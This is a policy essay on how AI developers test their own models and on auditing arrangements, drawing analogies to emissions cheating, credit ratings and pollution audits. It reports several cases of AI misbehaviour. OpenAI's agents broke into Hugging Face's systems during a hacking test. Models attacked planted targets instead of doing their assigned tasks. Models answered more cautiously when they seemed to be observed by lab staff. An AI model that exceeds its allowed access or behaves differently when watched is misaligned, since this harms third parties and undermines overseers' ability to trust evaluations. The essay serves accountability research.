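The American government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. State inspectors supply one part of the rating, and for years the homes supplied the other two, on staffing and residents' health. In *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System*, Katie Thomas (2014) of The New York Times looked at more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality and found that nearly two-thirds had four or five stars on the self-reported parts.

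The government later replaced the homes' staffing reports with payroll records. Jordan Rau (2018) of Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten of more than 14,000 homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average fall of 12%. The old reports covered only the two weeks before an inspection, so a home that expected inspectors could bring in extra nurses, count them correctly and still give a false impression of its staffing for the rest of the year.

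Hospital bills allow a stricter comparison for residents' injuries. *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used them to identify 150,828 serious falls among nursing home residents, only 57.5% of which the homes had reported. Homes may have omitted some falls through carelessness rather than concealment. Either way, unreported falls make a home look safer in the ratings than an equally dangerous home that keeps good records.

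Volkswagen went further and deceived the regulator with software that recognised emissions tests. Carmakers usually run the official American tests on their own cars and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen's software detected a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive, then turned on the full emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the agency's September 2015 notice. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

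Moving Volkswagen's emissions test to a government laboratory wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because the cars' software would have recognised the same test there. Researchers from West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen had an advantage because it controlled the product and knew the test in advance. AI developers have the same advantage when an outsider runs a benchmark they already know.

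Carmakers could also produce unrealistic figures without cheating. *From Laboratory to Road* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2016) compared official and everyday carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars and found that the gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Much of the increase came from carmakers learning to make fuller use of the tolerances in the official test procedure. A regulator that looks only for fraud would miss this kind of increase.

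### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

AI developers usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, largely because the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2.

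Comparing a new model with the last one is sensible for a single release but less safe over a long series. If each model is 3 points better than the last on some test and each gain counts as modest, ten releases add up to 30 points. Anthropic also refers to particular weaknesses, which provides some protection because the argument fails once a model overcomes them. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's view of which weaknesses matter.

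The company can also reword the threshold. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 description used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In the later version, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists in the world. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research.

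On AI research, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The second finding depends on an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI. Suppose, in an invented laboratory, AI leads 26% of the work and does it ten times as fast as people would, while people do another 10% without any speed-up. For the remaining 64%, people and AI work together. If they are 1.5 times as fast as people alone, the overall speed-up is

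1 ÷ (0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10) ≈ 1.8

If they are twice as fast, it is about 2.2. The company would fall above or below a twofold threshold depending on how much time it estimates AI saves in shared work, and that estimate would come mainly from its own employees.

Few firm tests were left even for earlier models. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that one set-up made a task 427 times faster, when the test's limit was 100 times. It says the decision on autonomy then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on their impressions. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi similarly complained that the later model's autonomy tests were "fully saturated and they're going on vibes". He still thought it reasonable to treat Opus 5 like Mythos where the two had similar abilities.

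Employees use the model for real work, so their impressions can be better evidence than a test that every new model passes. But they own shares, have colleagues waiting for a release and may not want to deliver bad news. An anonymous survey, published with its exact questions and the full distribution of answers, would be more convincing than a summary.

Limited outside evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion on AI research. METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access. It wrote its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could accurately say that external test results supported its decision, but it still made that decision itself.

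### OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra is a stronger example of a company reporting unwelcome news. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of danger needs sufficient safeguards before release. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, so the rating can delay work even on a model the company does not plan to sell. An internal group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework.

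A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. The definition gives no number for "many" and no minimum success rate for the attacks.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating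 system, starting from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI chose the stricter reading when it was unclear whether a browser and an operating system counted as "many" systems, although a company looking for an excuse could have argued that they did not. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported in August that it would. It also said it would initially limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

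The rating was only one cause of the delay. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the stronger safeguards to both the rating and the break-in. The break-in had made it much harder to play down another model's hacking ability, so Astra's rating doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without it.

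OpenAI also decided when Astra had become safe enough to release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts, written by OpenAI, to get round cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements if the tests are good. But OpenAI wrote the tests and wanted high safety scores on them, and the framework sets no minimum refusal rate. OpenAI's finding that Astra was dangerous therefore deserves more confidence than its finding that the danger was under control.

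### An index rated by the company's own model

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to follow work that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fifth of six levels on Epoch AI's scale. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the fourth level, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

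According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including workplace messages on Slack, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model chose the level. Anthropic therefore supplied both the records and the models that assessed them.

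A small bias in the judge could change the headline. Suppose it wrongly moved one in ten tasks from the level below up to "leads". If exactly 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, a reported 26% would correspond to a true share x, where

x + 0.1 × (90 − x) = 26

which makes x about 19%. An error of that size would matter to anyone using 20% as a threshold. It couldn't explain most of the rise since February, however, because it could add at most nine percentage points.

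It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the figure to be higher or lower. A high figure makes Claude look capable and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a joint slowdown at the frontier, but it also raises questions about whether the company is close to its own threshold for automated research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

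In August, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made by its AI agents, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detected it. To find out which, someone would have to insert known bad actions and count how many the monitor caught.

### Two scores for the same model

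A result can depend on the company even when an outsider runs the test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected to how the official version of ARC-AGI-3 handled a model's memory. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, as its own products do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

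When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two kinds of software harness on games that it keeps largely private, and published both results on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the neutral harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing memory.

| Reasoning setting | Neutral harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory management |
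|---|---|---|
| Highest | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch text reported Astra's 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the neutral harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake. Both of Astra's scores were accurate, but only its score on the neutral harness was comparable with Sol's. On that harness, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent improvement came from changing the harness.

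OpenAI has a good reason to want its models tested with the memory features turned on. Customers use them that way, so a test without those features understates what customers get. ARC Prize has an equally good reason to keep the neutral harness, which lets it compare models under the same conditions. It now reports both scores and labels them.

The argument becomes more awkward for a company if the test measures something dangerous. If ARC-AGI-3 tested hacking and safeguards applied at scores of 80% or higher, the company would have reason to call the neutral harness the fairer one. Attackers will use whatever set-up works best, so a regulator should go by the higher score. A simple rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with tools and settings at least as good as those they use to get the scores they advertise.

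### Companies as authors of the test

Besides taking tests and reporting the results, developers design tests, recommend how others should run them and describe what counts as good practice. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that this lets companies influence public decisions while appearing to do only technical work. In their view, companies and governments talk about evaluations as if evaluations were standards like those of the International Organization for Standardization.

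Abdu and Jacobs use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard, under which experts in a subject agree on a way to carry out a technical process and a recognised body typically approves and publishes it. A company's own benchmark may be technical without having gone through these steps. Its developers may be experts in AI but not in child safety, medicine or elections, even though the results influence decisions in those fields. Calling the benchmark a standard suggests that the relevant experts have agreed on it when they may not have.

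Anthropic's research index is a partial example. The company chose the categories and the rater, published its own results and suggested that other laboratories release comparable figures. If they do, its method could become the usual one before anyone has debated the alternatives. But the underlying scale came from Epoch AI, Anthropic described the index as a prototype, and someone has to publish a first version before others can criticise it.

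Companies can also take part in formal standard-setting, as developers did when they helped to draft China's national standard. The advantage of a formal process is that it can leave a record of who took part, who objected and who has the power to change the text.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) shows how companies have used the immaturity of evaluation to argue for caution in lawmaking. In 2024 Anthropic wrote to California that the "nascency" of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023 and encouraged the government to help develop them. Yew and Judge argue that such statements steer officials towards voluntary commitments and make companies the technical authority on their own regulation. They don't claim that the evaluations are useless or that the companies are insincere.

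The weaknesses of existing benchmarks show that the companies were right to call the science immature. Their position is consistent if they treat their own tests as rough guides, which they can revise more easily than a legislature can revise a law. It becomes hard to defend if a company presents the same tests as enough to establish that a model is safe to release.

### Why companies should still test their own models

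Developers can test their own models in ways that outsiders can't easily match. They can test a model while it is still in training, when a dangerous result can change how they build it. They can also use versions without safeguards, read the model's private reasoning and compare the model with earlier attempts. Their staff may have used the model for months, whereas the outside evaluator METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. Giving many outsiders access to a model without safeguards also risks theft or misuse.

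Measurement by the company can also be faster. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them and tightened its controls while testing continued. An agency that first had to negotiate access, hire specialists and build a secure laboratory might have needed months, during which OpenAI's staff would have kept using the model internally.

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 says that, without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model evaluated. It also reports worse behaviour than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The launch page, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gave more prominence to the best score to date on the company's main alignment test, which checks a model's conduct in thousands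 of simulated situations. A customer who read only the launch page would have had a better impression of the model than one who read the system card.

Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk from its models' own misconduct from very low to low, a change reflected in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Admissions like this can benefit a company by making its favourable claims more believable, but they are also useful to regulators because an employee or journalist can later hold the company to them.

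Letting the company run the test provides the benefits of access and speed, even if the company doesn't choose the model version, the amount of elicitation or the scoring rule. A regulator could fix those choices before testing begins and require the company to report every run, including abandoned ones. In the hacking example, the company's staff would still do the work, but they would have to carry out the thorough test and report 55%.

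## What changes when the company chooses and pays its auditor?

A company that hires an outside auditor gives up some control over the result, but it keeps much of that control if it chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. Credit-rating agencies and private pollution auditors have worked this way for decades. Their records show how the arrangement fails, and an experiment in India tested a way to fix it.

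### How credit ratings went wrong

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA the highest. Since the 1970s, the seller of a bond, called the issuer, has usually paid for its rating. Investors and regulators both use ratings. Under the simpler version of Basel II, a bank lending to a company rated AA- or better needed only a fifth of the capital required for the same loan to an unrated company, so a high rating saved the bank money even if no one there believed it.

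Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to certify many of them as AAA, including some that were far riskier. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the agency Moody's, as saying that a bank paid only if it got the rating it wanted. Otherwise it could adjust the deal or "try its luck with a competitor". Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that the government had certified these agencies. An agency that refused a generous rating lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

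Ratings that turned out too high could reflect bad forecasting or the issuers' payments to the agencies, and two studies cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) point to the payments. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

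### Honest raters, biased ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp show that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest and right on average, because the issuer can order several ratings and publish only the best. Some AI companies did this with their scores on Chatbot Arena. The problem is worse for complex assets, because the agencies' honest estimates vary more and the highest is well above the truth. Agencies nearly agree on simple assets, so a second rating isn't worth the fee.

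Suppose each extra step on the rating scale is worth $100,000 to an issuer and each rating costs $50,000. The agencies' errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 steps for a simple asset and 2 steps for a complex one.

| Ratings ordered | Average error of the highest, simple asset | Average error of the highest, complex asset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 steps | 1.13 steps |
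| 3 | 0.17 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.06 |

For the simple asset, a second rating would add only about $11,000, so the issuer stops at one. For the complex asset, a second rating adds $113,000, a third adds another $56,000, and a fourth would add only $37,000. The issuer therefore orders three and publishes a rating that is on average 1.7 steps too high.

This explains why the bias could stay hidden for thirty years after issuers began to pay. Issuers could always shop for ratings, but doing so became valuable only when the securities became complicated. In this model, more competition makes the problem worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. If investors ordered the ratings instead, the bias would shrink, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for information could collapse. One likely reason is that each investor would prefer to let someone else pay.

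Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In its model, agencies can inflate ratings to win business, and some investors take ratings at face value. Inflation is worse in a boom, when there are more trusting investors and less risk that a default will expose the agency. Competition between agencies can again do harm, because issuers can more easily shop for a favorable rating.

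Frontier models resemble the complex asset. METR's estimates of one model's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating, and two honest teams could easily disagree by as much. A developer could therefore get a flattering opinion by hiring several honest auditors and disclosing only the most favorable result. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge up front, which stops a fee from depending on the result but doesn't stop an issuer from withholding a rating it has paid for. Requiring AI developers to register each audit before it starts and disclose every result would address the withholding.

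### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has had private pollution auditors since 1996, when its High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the chimney gases and waste water, and reports to the state pollution regulator. The court's safeguards require auditors to get a new certificate every two years, allow certificates to be revoked for false reports, and bar any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running.

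The safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable.

The researchers and the regulator then changed the terms for a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, over two years. The change had four parts:

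- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

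The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat some readings at these plants too, to compare false reporting under the two systems.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney gas), but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures, compared with 19% of the repeat readings, lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new terms, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

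Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. The same firms were more truthful when a false report no longer helped them win work, so the improvement wasn't just a result of using better auditors.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a very dirty plant could avoid them without getting down to the limit. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison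 group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it roughly in half.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no group of plants in the second year had the other three parts without the bonuses. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. If nobody acts on an AI audit, paying auditors to be accurate may improve the reports without changing the models.

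### What a small market could copy

Gujarat had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and few teams can test for the most dangerous skills. Random assignment can still work with very few auditors. Suppose one of three auditors is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor will pick the lenient one for every release, while random assignment would give it that auditor for three releases in a row only one time in 27. But if only one team can run a particular test, such as whether a model can help with biological weapons, random assignment is impossible for that test.

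The central pool is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies pay into, because many assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies whose products they test. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool the money, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Contributions would have to be compulsory because there are so few payers. If five companies paid equal shares, one that disliked an audit could withdraw a fifth of the budget.

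With 20 major audits a year, re-checking a fifth of them would produce only four comparisons, too few to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. A second team could instead repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit, provided the developer keeps the exact version of the model that was tested.

Accuracy bonuses are the hardest part to transfer to AI because no instrument measures the true chance that a model will help cause a disaster, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and rewards the inspector for reporting it. An AI regulator could similarly give auditors a model with a planted flaw and pay them for finding it. Success would be good evidence that an auditor can find flaws of that kind, but weaker evidence that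 it can find others.

AI auditors depend on the company for access as well as money. A Gujarat plant risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, but an AI evaluator usually gets access only if the developer allows it. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A pool would not remove that fear, so an assigned auditor would also need a legal right of access.

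### Who chooses, who pays and who loses

The proposals for AI audits differ in who selects the auditor and in what a lenient one stands to lose.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does a lenient auditor risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer | Its licence and reputation |
| Assigned private auditors | A regulator, by lot | A common pool | Its accuracy bonus and future assignments |
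| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's money, and the auditor's contract with it |
| Testing funded by insurers jointly | The insurers | The insurers | The insurers' support, if claims rise |
| Public auditor | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Political and public blame |

The first arrangement is the one legislators have taken up. It comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that industry bodies with that knowledge lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

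In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve the outcome, and keeps auditing them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write detailed requirements, monitor the company and penalise it. Competition is meant to make private regulators invest in better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. They also think one private regulator could hold licences in many countries.

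Fathom, an American non-profit, has turned a related idea into model legislation that relies on independent verification organizations. Its voluntary version, as Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes it, would give a certified developer a rebuttable presumption in court that it had met a heightened standard of care, so an injured person would have to prove that it hadn't. Developers would then benefit from the certificate even if nobody trusted it, just as a high rating reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

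Scholl objects that competition will push these verifiers toward less thorough audits. A thorough audit takes longer and costs more than a quick one. If both lead to the same certificate, developers have reason to buy the quick one, and a verifier that insists on more loses clients. In some markets, such as buildings, buyers would object because they don't want to own something that might burn down. But an AI company's customers don't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and some may see a light audit as a sign that the company concentrates on features they want. Scholl also has little faith in punishment after the event, citing the $745,000 fine paid by the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange.

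Supporters' best answer is that the government judges verifiers by outcomes and can revoke their licences. This is convincing for frequent, visible harms. If banks checked by one verifier let through twice as much fraud as banks checked by another, an agency can find out within months. The answer fails for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier and a strict one would have identical records until the first disaster.

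Fathom has partly accepted the point. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. The paper concedes that a competitive market is a more natural fit for voluntary verification.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly, and that drug companies don't approve their own medicines. In both cases, a government agency that the company can't replace makes the final decision. The article's third example, the audit of a public company's accounts, is closer to the bill, and there the company pays the auditor.

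A second defence is that the government will decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, another opinion piece, assigns that task to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, working with security agencies and outside experts. Under a public standard, verifiers could still compete on how thoroughly they check, though no longer on how they define safety. Gujarat's auditors also worked to government limits, and they reported a large share of the plants that exceeded those limits as just within them.

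Scholl thinks that random assignment would remove the conflict of interest but also the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. The Gujarat bonuses suggest a way around this, since auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. An AI regulator could give more assignments to the auditors that find the most planted flaws or whose results best survive repetition. This would reward better methods, though only for the dangers that planted flaws and repeat tests can imitate.

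### Making insurers pay for mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing developer-selected verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake out of its own capital, so it has a reason to examine the developer properly, charge more for dangerous conduct and refuse cover if necessary.

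Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. LawAI replies that insurance tends to improve care where people had too little reason to be careful. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant isn't rewarded for protecting the neighbours too, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits because it has fewer claims to pay. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the early example of Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick in a city of closely packed wooden houses.

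AI insurers have few losses to learn from, whereas Franklin's company could learn from frequent fires, and several insurers want less exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would in effect ban the developer from operating.

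Very large losses are another problem, because the insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer has $1 billion of cover. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve the risk.

| | Expected loss per year | Expected saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $100 million | $50 million |
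| The insurer | $1 million | $0.5 million |

The safeguard's benefit to society is ten times its cost, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it and has little reason to demand it. Raising the compulsory cover helps only up to the amount insurers have the capital to pay. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents. A developer would have a reason to buy the safeguard if the government charged for this protection according to the developer's risk, but almost none if the protection were free.

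CSIS also wants governments to license verifiers, and it wants a national database of AI incidents to give insurers the figures they lack on the frequency and size of losses. Insurance and verification could well work together, because an insurer without its own AI experts would have to hire an auditor. That auditor would have a better reason to be thorough than one whose client wants a certificate, because the insurer loses money if the assessment is wrong.

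Insurers could also pay for tests jointly, as American car insurers do through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Safer cars mean fewer claims, and the institute doesn't need carmakers' cooperation because it can buy the same cars as the public. An AI equivalent could test the public versions of models for the faults that lead to ordinary claims. Tech Policy Press describes one such claim, in which the solar installer Wolf River Electric sued Google for $110 million over false search results that it blames for $24 million in lost sales. But an insurers' laboratory couldn't buy an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and tests for the worst dangers often need one of these. It would therefore be best suited to harms common enough to show up in insurers' accounts.

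### The case for public auditors

Governments can also audit companies themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, in fields including aircraft, medical software and company accounts. It divides each audit into three steps: designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only the auditors.

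Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, and the market had only a few companies. Frontier AI fits this description closely. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, overseen by officials, could check companies' governance and security and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

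The comparison describes who audits each industry but, as Stein and colleagues say, doesn't measure how well they do it. An industry could have public auditors because they work better, or because a past scandal made private ones politically impossible.

Staffing is the obvious difficulty. As a rough first approximation based on nuclear safety and life sciences, Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people for AI audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Governments would compete for those people with some of the richest companies in the world. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public and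 outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees, which would let the budget grow with the industry.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has also argued that private verification can keep the facts about a model separate from the political choice of what to do about them. Scholl doubts this, because solid evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. Both public and private auditors are open to pressure. A minister can put pressure on a public auditor, but a developer can't dismiss it for an unwelcome result. For the few tests where a lenient answer could lead to many deaths, protection from the developer seems more important than protection from ministers. For routine checks of a company's procedures, the shortage of public staff is a good reason to use private firms, as long as the company doesn't choose them.

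### Who audits frontier models in 2026

AI auditing is not yet a recognised profession, and Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Auditors come from non-profits, government institutes, universities and private firms.

METR is among the best known of the non-profits. It says it is funded by donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. These companies have also given it access to models and tokens, effectively for free. METR therefore doesn't rely on developers' fees, but it couldn't do much of its work without their cooperation. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

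Britain's AI Security Institute is the main example of a public evaluator. It reports that the international network of government institutes it belongs to completed its first guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators in 2026. If evaluators follow common methods, it is easier to see when a developer has chosen one that reaches milder conclusions than the rest. Outside government, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits.

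Developers still mostly decide when to bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and third parties add to either stage "where appropriate". Fortune (2026) reported that Europe's Code of Practice expects developers of systemic-risk models to give external evaluators free access for testing. This helps small organisations that couldn't afford thousands of hours on an expensive model, but it doesn't settle what they get to see.

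Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done either way. He wants auditors to question staff. A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The differences were small on average, but they are a reason for auditors to run some tests without identifying themselves.

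The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions covering access, pay that depends on the result, and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest. A ban on such pay would rule out the bargain McGuire described at the rating agencies, and recusal would keep someone who owns shares in a developer from assessing its model. Neither would stop the developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

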